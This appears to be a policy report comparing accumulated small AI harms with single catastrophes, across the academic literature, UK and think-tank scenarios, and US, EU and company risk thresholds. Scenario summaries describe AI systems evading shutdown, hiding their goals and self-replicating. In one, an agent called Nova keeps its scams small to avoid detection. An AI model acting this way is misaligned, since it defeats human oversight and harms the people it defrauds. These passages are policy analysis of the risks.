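- **Harms**: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales lists four kinds of misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons), along with accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power.
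- **Interaction**: these harms will together be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe**: the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the harms interact. Bales supports this claim by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with all the others. This could happen in four ways. Inequality and unemployment could produce unrest that weakens the state. Responding to constant attacks and accidents could exhaust institutions, much as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could buy protection from the harms and lose interest in fixing them. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

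Mass misuse contributes mainly through exhaustion and disinformation. The other two mechanisms depend on inequality, which AI could increase even if nobody misused it. Someone could therefore accept all of Bales's argument and still doubt that scams and fakes would cause collapse on their own.

Bales also describes endings other than the one in the 2040 story. A weakened society might let a few people take nearly all power, gradually hand its decisions to AI systems that serve it badly, or fail to stop an AI takeover. In a footnote, Bales adds that such a society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. If years of fraud and disinformation leave health agencies short of money and public trust, an engineered pandemic will kill more people, so part of the benefit of preventing small harms is that a catastrophe would kill fewer people.

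Bales aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. Interactions between harms can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales acknowledges this but deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, and so does not settle whether the harms would on balance make one another worse.

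*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another slow route to catastrophe, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgement. This could happen without misuse, because ordinary competition would push companies and governments to hand control to AI.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because Kasirzadeh sets no value for the critical threshold. A related objection is that such a complex process is impossible to predict. Kasirzadeh argues that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring to detect early signs of instability, though a monitoring office would still have to know what to measure.

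Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), treats financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low, so a long period without serious trouble was poor evidence of safety.

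Central banks now run *stress tests*, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A stress test measures how much margin is left, so regulators can use it without knowing exactly where the system would break. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop comparable tests for the effects of AI on society.

Even with such tests, officials might not act. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that each new use of AI adds very little risk, so a regulator who considers them one at a time may never find a reason for caution. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Vredenburgh was discussing, reply that the total risk must at some point pass the acceptable limit, even if nobody can tell when. They are right in principle, but their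 reply gives little help to an official deciding whether to act this year.

Kasirzadeh also called for computer simulations. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single institution, a financial market. Simulated agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days, and a few of them carry out a "pump and dump" scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at an inflated price. A run counts as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely while either prices become badly distorted or the market comes under severe liquidity stress, which makes trading difficult.

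Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, then became much more common as their share rose over a narrow range. With 100 agents, the probability of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them were harmful. With 2,000 agents, the figure was only 2.2%, although the number of harmful agents needed still rose from about 5 to 44. Across six market sizes, Zhang and colleagues found that the number needed grew roughly as the total number of agents to the power of 0.78. Doubling the size of the market would therefore require about 70% more harmful agents to bring it down. Letting information reach more agents lowered the threshold, while making agents more inclined to follow one another barely changed it.

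This gives some support to the idea that many small manipulations can have a threshold effect. It does not show where real thresholds lie, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not intend their cut-offs to do so. Because collapse is defined as passing fixed cut-offs, its probability could climb steeply even if the underlying damage grew smoothly. A market that passed them one day and recovered the next would still count as collapsed, so the experiment does not test whether the damage lasts. The researchers also tried three other forms of manipulation, and under one of them the market never collapsed within the range they tested.

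### How small the harms are

The 2040 story includes bioterrorism, which is a single catastrophe rather than one of the small harms. A defender can reply that nobody releases a pathogen in the final sequence of events, so the story would work almost as well without the laboratories.

The trigger is harder to remove. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile world, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a historic disaster in any year. The 2040 story is therefore a hybrid, in which small harms weaken society and a very large one then causes its collapse.

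The best reply is that small harms can lead to collapse by making society less able to survive a shock that something else causes. Suppose such an attack has a 5% chance of happening in a given decade, and that it leads to permanent collapse one time in 1,000 in a healthy society but one time in ten in a weakened one. The accumulated harms would then raise the risk of collapse a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%, even if no fraud or fake were among the immediate causes.

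This reply works, but it equally supports people who worry about single events. The risk in the example is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that society fails to survive it, so halving either number halves the risk. If securing power grids is easier than restoring public trust, a planner who fully accepts the accumulative hypothesis should still start with the grids.

### Repair between shocks

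Societies usually respond as damage accumulates. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, builds a critique of Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues around this point, arguing that feedback in both accounts only makes the risks worse and that people look on without organising or fighting back. Workers have resisted new technologies before, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also have different institutions, so they are unlikely to all move towards the same disaster together.

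The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who draws accumulating risk as a zigzag to allow for "local recoveries" and asks in a footnote when corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. But the 2040 story contains almost no successful corrections. For instance, nobody secures the household devices after the first wave of break-ins.

A simple model shows why repair matters so much. Suppose each shock does 4 points of damage, and society repairs half of the outstanding damage before the next one. The damage just after each shock levels off at 8 points, because society then repairs 4 points and the next shock adds 4. In general, it levels off at *d*/*g*, where *d* is the damage from each shock and *g* is the fraction repaired between shocks. If society collapses at 50 points, it can withstand repeated 4-point shocks as long as it repairs more than 8% of the damage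 each time.

More frequent shocks leave less time for repair. If they come twice as often and repair continues at the same speed, *g* falls from 50% to about 29% and the damage levels off at around 14 points, which is worse but still far from collapse. If exhausted institutions repair only 5% between shocks, the damage rises towards 80 points, and society collapses before it gets there. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends much more on whether small harms reduce the capacity for repair, which is the mechanism Bales describes, than on how many there are.

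Historical evidence suggests that repeated shocks can instead make societies more resilient. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough measure of human activity. Populations that had downturns more often tended to have shallower ones and recover from them better. If modern institutions behave the same way, years of small frauds might leave banks better prepared for a large one.

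The same study gives pessimists some support. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 133 of the 154 ended before activity had returned to its earlier level. Another downturn often interrupted the recovery. Riris and colleagues studied whole populations over centuries, so their results are weak evidence about whether a court or a payment system can recover from AI misuse in a few years. The sample may also over-represent resilient populations, because a population destroyed by one disaster could not experience another.

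Jedlička recognises a similar problem, warning that the record of past self-correction may reflect survivorship bias and that a cognitively superior AI could disrupt societies in unprecedented ways. Resisting AI does not necessarily repair the harm it causes, and Jedlička expects that reactions could include violent conflict, which might do more damage than the harms that provoked it. People can also cause a failure by expecting it, as when customers who wrongly think a bank is insolvent withdraw their money and ruin it.

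### A strong claim and a weak one

The *strong claim* is that accumulated small harms can lead to the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, while the *weak claim* is that they can make a particular institution fail at a core function.

The strong claim requires a disaster from which humanity never recovers, and people often rebuild after disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) assigns a separate probability to humanity avoiding a permanent end once a civilisation-scale catastrophe has occurred. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and humanity would avoid a permanent end in 95% of cases, the overall chance of a permanent end by this route is 0.5%. Even if accumulated harms make a catastrophe more likely, humanity might still recover from it.

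Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but not that the damage is permanent, since most of those disruptions eased within a few years. Connections between countries also spread help, such as the vaccines that were developed in a few countries and reached most of the others, although unequally and often late.

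Kasirzadeh allows for a "weaker interpretation" in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one. This report's weak claim is even more modest because it concerns one institution at a time. Its advantage is that people can already check it against real frauds, intrusions and fakes.

The result would also bear on the strong claim. Civilisation could hardly collapse while its courts, banks and governments all continued to work, so the strong claim can be true only if the weak one is. But the weak claim could be true without the strong one, since a court could fail under a flood of fake evidence without bringing down anything else, and a later government could rebuild it.

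If institutions under heavy attack keep working, that counts against both claims, but less so if they are using up reserves to do it. A fraud office that copes by hiring permanent staff can continue as long as it has the budget. If it instead cancels training and asks investigators to work every weekend, it may clear just as many cases this year, but it is closer to failure.

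## What the British government's AI scenarios of 2023 and 2026 include

An official who tests a policy against a set of imagined futures tests it only against the harms those futures contain. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government on science, has published two such sets. It prepared the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. Its successor, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), appeared in June 2026.

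The office used much the same method in 2023 and 2026, so readers can compare how the two sets of scenarios treat large numbers of small crimes. AI became far more capable in the three years between them. One of the five 2023 scenarios is largely about such crimes, but fraud and scams appear in none of the five from 2026, although an annex mentions them.

### How 32 futures became five

Both sets of scenarios, neither of which is a forecast, leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can ask how a proposed policy would change each one.

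The method starts from *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and are hard to predict. In 2023 the office collected 27 narrow questions through reading and workshops, then grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Each heading became an axis with two extreme outcomes. The access axis, for example, runs from big technology companies controlling the models to start-ups and open-source developers competing with them.

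Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that made little sense, leaving thirteen. Experts then voted to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The more than 70 experts who contributed to the project thought open access fitted best with slow progress, which gives open-source developers time to catch up. However, one of the final five scenarios combines fully open access with the most capable AI.

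Misuse was one of the 27 narrow questions, but the office put it under the level-of-use axis, beside professional skills and public opinion. It described the two ends of that axis by how far people and businesses adopt AI, without mentioning crime. It did not mention deliberate misuse in the safety axis either. The office therefore brought misuse in mainly when it wrote the stories.

In 2026 the Government Office for Science kept these five axes almost unchanged and added a sixth, the effect on jobs. It renamed the safety axis "security", which now explicitly includes malicious use. Six axes would give 64 combinations, but the office describes no new round of elimination or voting. It rewrote all the evidence and stories and replaced one of the five futures.

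### Scams in the "Wild West"

Two of the 2023 scenarios have the top score of 5 for open access. Roughly speaking, one is a case of many small harms and the other of a single catastrophe.

In "AI 'Wild West'", the systems are only moderately capable but very numerous, and some of the most advanced come from authoritarian states. Easy-to-use tools let anyone clone a voice. Criminal groups run scams and frauds, many people fall victim to organised crime, and other countries steal trade secrets on a large scale. The Government Office for Science illustrated the scenario with AI-generated pictures, including one of an identity theft victim and one of a police officer looking at rising crime figures.

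The big companies' safety systems work fairly well in this future, but there are too many criminals and too many different systems to monitor easily. "Authorities are struggling with the volume and diversity of misuse", and the immediate crisis makes it hard for countries to agree on a long-term solution. The office asks whether the police would need AI of their own to keep up. This is plainly an aggregate-harm scenario, although "struggling" could mean that authorities have adapted with great difficulty or that they are failing.

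The other open future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", is closer to a single-event scenario. Open-source developers discover how to combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and a small number of people quickly use them to do great damage. The first attacks are on infrastructure and public services. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing biological weapons, and it seems that one will eventually succeed.

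### What "Open Frontier" leaves out

Annex C of the 2026 report matches each new scenario with the closest one from 2023, and pairs "Open Frontier" with the earlier "Wild West". In "Open Frontier", open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and businesses prefer them because they are cheaper. AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and criminal groups and states attack frequently. Operators sometimes lose control of a system, which then gathers resources, coordinates vast numbers of copies and evades attempts to shut it down. Malicious users could also exploit the models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, which serve both research and weapons.

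Misuse is still common in "Open Frontier", and the summary includes the phrase "widespread malicious use". But crime against ordinary people, such as fraud using cloned voices, no longer appears. The targets are mainly computer systems, critical infrastructure and states.

The 2026 scenarios leave out fraud, although the evidence behind them covers it. Annex B, which sets out that evidence, lists the risks of malicious use in section 3.4, starting with content for fraud. The same section mentions a report by the AI company Anthropic that North Korean operatives had used AI to obtain jobs fraudulently at large American companies. Fraud is also missing from the headline findings of 2026. The 2023 findings included it among the existing risks that better AI could make worse. The 2026 version says that existing harms could worsen significantly, but its examples are cyberattacks, dual-use science,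 AI outside human control and human dependence on AI.

Annex C gives two reasons for the differences between "Wild West" and "Open Frontier". The office wanted to show more of the opportunities that open models would bring, and it lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to represent a slowdown in progress. Neither reason concerns fraud or required leaving it out. Voice cloning already works with much less capability than "Open Frontier" assumes.

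The 2026 scenarios give less space than those of 2023 to both kinds of misuse by members of the public, many small harms and one spectacular attack. That space went mostly to unemployment and to AI that escapes control. The office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off", a future in which notable developers no longer release open-weight models and the main danger is an AI system that hides its own goals. "Take-Off" still includes a warning that terrorists could do severe harm if they got hold of the technology, but no plot is under way. The number of futures with fully open access fell from two of the five in 2023 to one in 2026.

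Two other futures in the 2026 set include accumulated harm. In "Slow Burn", where progress disappoints, fake media routinely create false accounts of major events. Before elections, hostile states send large numbers of AI agents to argue with voters online, and trust in democratic processes erodes. The damage comes from the combined effect of many fakes rather than from any single one.

In "Transformation Economy", AI gives everyone cheap access to skills such as legal drafting and financial modelling, and the loss of friction "overwhelms institutions". This sounds like a threshold effect, though ordinary use causes it rather than misuse. The Government Office for Science gives the idea half a sentence and doesn't say which institutions it means.

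Fraud appears only in an annex. The office describes its futures as deliberately broad and encourages each department to write its own detailed versions, so the Home Office could put fraud back. But the one worked example in the 2026 report suggests that a theme can easily get lost when a department adapts the futures. The Department of Health and Social Care chose three of the five, all with highly capable AI, because it wanted to study how the health system would use such AI. That choice was sensible for its purpose, but it excluded "Open Frontier", the only future with fully open access. A planner who started from the department's version would not see the fraud or the conditions that make it cheap to commit.

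### One score for two kinds of danger

Each future in the 2026 set has a score from 1 to 5 on each axis. Malfunctions and malicious use are "severe and widespread" at the bottom of the security axis and "less frequent and severe" at the top. The axis also covers whether people can control AI systems and understand their reasoning. Even for misuse alone, the score combines how often harm happens with how bad it is.

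The two invented futures from the start of this report show the problem. An analyst could give each future separate marks for frequency and severity, where 5 is the safest. The future with ten million small frauds a year would get 1 for frequency and 5 for severity. The future with a single enormous attack would get 5 for frequency and 1 for severity. In a third future, a country has a moderate number of moderately serious crimes.

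| Future | Frequency mark | Severity mark | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million small frauds a year | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| One enormous attack | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate crime | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average is the same for all three. Taking the lower mark separates the moderate country from the other two, but the frauds and the attack still get the same result. Any other formula that treats frequency and severity equally has the same problem, because swapping a 1 and a 5 doesn't change its result.

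A formula that gave severity more weight would separate those two futures, but it would give the same score to other futures that differ. Five possible marks for frequency and five for severity make 25 pairs, and there are only five scores, so at least one score must cover five or more pairs. If the analyst also marked malfunctions separately from misuse, there would be 625 combinations, and at least 125 of them would have the same score.

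The office publishes no formula, and presumably it used judgement. But its scores show the problem, because scenarios with different kinds of harm get the same score. "Slow Burn" and "Transformation Economy" both get 4 for security. In "Slow Burn", cyberattacks are prevalent and fakes are routine, but defences generally keep pace. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems mostly behave as intended, but serious incidents of misuse persist. "Wild West" and "Open Frontier" both get 2, although "Wild West" is full of scams and "Open Frontier" has rogue AI systems that cause service outages. The second comparison is looser because the office changed the definition of the axis between the two sets of scenarios.

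Readers of the stories can see these differences, so the score does little harm at that stage. It matters more when someone uses scores to choose which futures to keep. A planner who wants a varied set may discard one of two futures because their scores match, even though they call for different policies. A 24-hour hold on first payments would prevent many frauds but do nothing about an engineered virus, which calls for a measure such as screening DNA orders.

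The remedy is to use two axes, one for how many harms occur and one for how bad the worst of them is. That would double the number of combinations from 64 to 128, giving a team twice as many to check for coherence. The extra work still seems worthwhile, because without the second axis the scenarios would have the same ambiguity as the expert survey, whose $100 billion could mean one disaster or a five-year total. Counting only single incidents, as some laws do, removes the ambiguity but leaves out the frauds entirely.

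### The same questions for other scenarios

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control the most advanced systems. Unlike the British sets, they are stories with specific dates and invented companies, elections and crises.

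Four questions make the comparison more systematic:

- **Fraud**: does the story mention fraud or scams, whoever commits them? A general phrase such as "malicious use" is not enough.
- **Volume**: does it describe frauds, intrusions or fakes as numerous or increasing? Military and intelligence operations by states do not count.
- **Plot**: would later events have to change if the small misuses were taken out?
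- **Institution**: does an institution do its job worse because of them? A general loss of trust is not enough.

The table covers the British futures that score 5 for access, followed by all five of the think tank's scenarios.

| Scenario | Fraud | Volume | Plot | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wild West" (Britain, 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Unpredictable Advanced AI" (Britain, 2023) | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
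| "Open Frontier" (Britain, 2026) | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| "Plateau" | Yes | Yes | In one ending | In one ending |
| "Big AI" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Diplomacy" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Arms race" | No | No | No | No |
| "Take-off" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable, and a second reader might change two or three. For example, "Open Frontier" gets "unclear" for institutions because frequent attacks disrupt critical infrastructure, but the attackers in the story are "hostile actors", who may be states.

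The Centre for Future Generations gives the fullest account of accumulated harm in "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings of "Plateau". In December 2027 a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and uncensored versions spread online. The automated hackers aren't especially sophisticated, but their "sheer volume overwhelms unprotected systems". Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, cripples shops, logistics networks and municipal governments. In the costliest single event described, American authorities shut down infected servers to contain a breach, and the shutdown itself does billions of dollars of damage.

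By mid-2029 governments have invested in defence, small firms are reluctantly paying AI companies for protection, and people live in a state of "constant vigilance". On this report's scale, some town halls fail for a time and society as a whole adapts. Such an outcome could not easily appear in the British sets, because they leave out new government action and therefore much of the adaptation. Their "struggling" authorities are a starting point for policy, not a prediction that the authorities would fail. In the other ending of "Plateau", cybercrime also rises, but large companies and essential services defend themselves well and daily life continues.

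In "Diplomacy", a user tells an AI agent called Nova to make quick profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to rented servers and starts sending scam messages, keeping each theft small enough to avoid detection. Investigators notice that several scam campaigns share Nova's writing style. By the time its developer shuts it down, Nova has made about $140,000, as much as 70 of the $2,000 frauds in the opening example. The incident leads to an international summit and joint funding for safety research. Governments are frightened because an AI system escaped, and the money hardly matters to anyone in the story.

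The "Take-off" scenario shows the contrast between the two kinds of misuse most clearly. As open models spread, hacking increases and sectors with weak technology suffer frequent outages. Most organisations buy better defences, and American officials, though worried, approve the release of another open model. Then terrorists use an open-weight model to design a virus and release it at an airport. A lockdown stops the outbreak after a few deaths. Governments respond far more forcefully than they did to years of small attacks, cracking down on laboratories, monitoring wastewater on a massive scale and requiring ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings.

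*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a single story with two endings. A fictional American company automates its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race. In one ending a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons, and in the other the company slows down and regains control. The story is about who controls the most advanced systems, so criminals using downloaded models play little part in it. Fraud by ordinary criminals drives none of these events and causes no institution to fail.

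### Why a scenario might leave fraud out

Disasters may be more vivid than crime statistics, but that explains little about what changed between the two British sets of scenarios. The experts who voted in 2023 kept "Wild West", although a vote for "interesting" futures might seem to favour drama, and a person whose identity has been stolen is easy to picture. Vividness could explain why the virus in "Take-off" changes policy when the outages do not.

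The demands of plot are a better explanation for some works. A story told month by month needs dated events, and ten million frauds don't happen on a single date. In "Decentralised mayhem", the Centre for Future Generations solves this by having the flood of harms start with one breach of one model's safeguards. *AI 2027* also needs turning points but uses different ones. The British futures, however, mostly describe conditions in 2030 under fixed headings, so "Open Frontier" could have included a sentence about fraud under "Security" with no other changes.

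The sponsor's remit may have had some influence. The 2026 project team came from the Government Office for Science, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, none of which is mainly concerned with policing or consumer protection. But the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice took part in the workshops. The 2023 scenarios also covered ordinary crime, although they were written in a hurry for a summit on the safety of the most advanced AI, which was at least as good a reason to neglect it.

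The most defensible reason is that planners already know about fraud. The Government Office for Science made this argument in 2023, when it listed some changes as fairly certain and assumed them in all five futures. One was that AI was already making existing harms worse and would continue to do so. Scenarios are meant to explore what people cannot predict, and something that happens in every future does not distinguish them. Nobody has much practice with rogue AI either, whereas police forces and banks already have fraud teams.

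This argument justifies leaving fraud off the axes but not out of the stories. Fraud may be nearly certain to grow, but how much is uncertain, and the amount matters if banks or police forces have a threshold. The 2023 report says that the future severity and frequency of malicious use are uncertain.

A lack of space may explain the rest. The Government Office for Science says that each story covers only the most pressing issues, and that points raised in one may apply to all. An editor could have cut fraud to make room for rogue AI systems, without anyone deciding that fraud no longer mattered.

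This evidence is not enough to show that scenario writers systematically neglect small harms. Two of the four works, the 2023 British set and the think tank's, contain a future in which many small misuses drive events from beginning to end, or nearly so, and the other two do not. Even if the four were a random sample, the share of all AI scenario sets without such a future could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

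The scenario sets were not chosen at random and are not independent of one another. One British set is a revision of the other. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, advised the think tank on its scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are acknowledged in both the think tank's work and the 2026 British set. A fair test would need dozens of sets, chosen without regard to what they contain about crime, and at least two people separately answering the four questions for each set.

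## Laws and company policies that count harm one incident at a time

Lawmakers who put the word "catastrophe" into a statute have to decide whether it means one disaster or a yearly total, though scenario writers can leave this vague. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for "catastrophic risk". It defines that risk in terms of a single disaster, so ten million small frauds in a year would not count.

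### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore decides what the plan has to cover. The online archive AGORA reproduces the statute as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm that meets three conditions:

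- **Size**: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
- **Unity**: the harm arises from "a single incident".
- **Conduct**: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Those crimes are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes taking money by false pretences, so fraud is on the list.

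Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack costs $1.1 billion, and in the same year 500,000 AI-assisted frauds cost their victims $10,000 each, or $5 billion in total. The frauds do more than four times as much damage, but only the attack is large enough to count, because each fraud is a hundred-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold.

Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human supervision. If human hackers chose the targets and directed the model at each step, the attack would fall outside the definition however much it cost. Human direction makes no difference when the model helps with a weapon, so the law does cover a terrorist who gets expert help with a pathogen.

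| Case | Largest single loss | Conduct on the list? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | $1.1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack that human hackers direct | $1.1 billion | No | No |
| 500,000 frauds by unsupervised AI agents | $10,000 | Yes | Probably not |
| 500,000 frauds that people direct | $10,000 | No | No |

The third case is debatable because the statute does not define "incident". If one AI agent ran all 500,000 frauds from the same servers, a lawyer could argue that they were a single $5 billion incident. The bill's history counts against this argument. An earlier version, described in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", while lowering the casualty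 threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. A court would probably ask why they removed the words that best describe a fraud campaign.

Restoring those words would cover a few enormous campaigns, but not the hypothetical scenario in which thousands of unconnected groups steal $20 billion a year. If 5,000 groups stole equal amounts, each would take $4 million, or 0.4% of the threshold. A law that counted the whole $20 billion would have to add up crimes by people who had never met, and someone would have to find out which model each of them had used.

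Many fraudsters could also avoid the law by using models below the frontier. The legislature noted in its findings that smaller or older models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation, but it did not say the same about accumulated harm. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

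The omission matters more because one of SB 53's main purposes is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to make this choice easier by requiring companies to disclose what they know. But frontier developers have to report only "critical safety incidents". These are harms from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The state's Office of Emergency Services will summarise these reports every year from 2027. Legislators could not tell from the reports or the summaries whether AI-assisted frauds numbered in the thousands or the millions.

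California may soon widen its reporting rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, reports that officials recommended expanding incident reports and letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. More reports of smaller incidents would help, but someone would still have to add up the harm across them.

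### The same test in New York, and a wider one in Europe

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition almost word for word, including "a single incident" and the condition about human supervision. It does not count a fall in a company's share price as a loss of property, so a hack that cost a company $200 million in cash and $2 billion in market value would be well below the threshold.

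New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final New York rules take effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law with a "virtually identical" definition of catastrophic risk takes effect the same day, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

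The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a much wider definition. It defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of deaths or euros and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so the 500,000 frauds could qualify. But they would have to depend on the abilities of the most advanced models, and many frauds do not.

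The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, shows developers how to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, which includes using deception or persuasion to distort the behaviour of large populations.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, so they cannot ignore fraud, but the Code does not specifically require them to assess it. Of the four named risks, harmful manipulation most clearly allows for accumulated harm. A campaign that slightly misled millions of people could qualify even if no single message did much damage.

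A company may still read the European rules with disasters in mind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its sample policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), mainly on the Code's safety chapter and wrote it for an imaginary developer trying to address "potential catastrophic risks". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as systemic risk any "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" that arise when the company builds, stores, uses or releases its most advanced models. Much of this definition's wording matches California's law, though its limits may differ.

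### Higher thresholds inside the companies

The main AI developers had written policies on extreme risks before these laws required them to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That dollar figure is at least 200 times California's threshold of $1 billion.

OpenAI's definition does not require a single incident, so many smaller harms could together meet its severity criterion. Half of the estimated $442 billion that scammers stole worldwide in 2024–25 would be enough, if AI were responsible for that half. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the risk is also plausible, measurable, novel and irreversible. Fraud may not count as novel or irreversible, because it long predates AI and banks can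 often refund victims.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing one on 1 September, when it judged its Astra model the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Stronger safeguards against that ability may also stop small intrusions, so a policy written for catastrophes can reduce some small harms too. It will do little about fake invoices, because a much weaker model can write them.

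When it began in 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined catastrophe in a similar way, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The policy's thresholds for stricter safeguards are based on a model's abilities, such as giving significant help with biological weapons, rather than on amounts of loss.

Google DeepMind also uses thresholds for abilities. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, several of them refer to "additional expected harm" on a severe scale, without a figure for deaths or dollars. Expected harm could in principle include many small losses, but the company applies the phrase to particular dangers, such as weapons and high-impact cyberattacks, and not to ordinary fraud. That version also added harmful manipulation to the list.

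OpenAI had moved the other way a few months earlier. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would drop persuasion from the categories it tracked and address it instead through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would monitor use of its models after release for signs of violations.

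The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", the company's label for less understood risks that it continues to study. He accepted that society would have to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused the company.

OpenAI's approach is reasonable for individually small harms, because its staff can learn from early cases and adjust. A test before release may also be a poor guide to how thousands of different users will behave. But monitoring works only while the company runs the model itself. The company can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, so a check before release is the developer's last chance to catch problems with those models.

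### The division-of-labour reply

This may be a sensible division of labour, since fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and banks, phone companies and online platforms already have duties to prevent it. The Governor of California lists fraud and deepfakes among the subjects that other California laws address, and the duties in New York's RAISE Act add to those a developer already has. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold.

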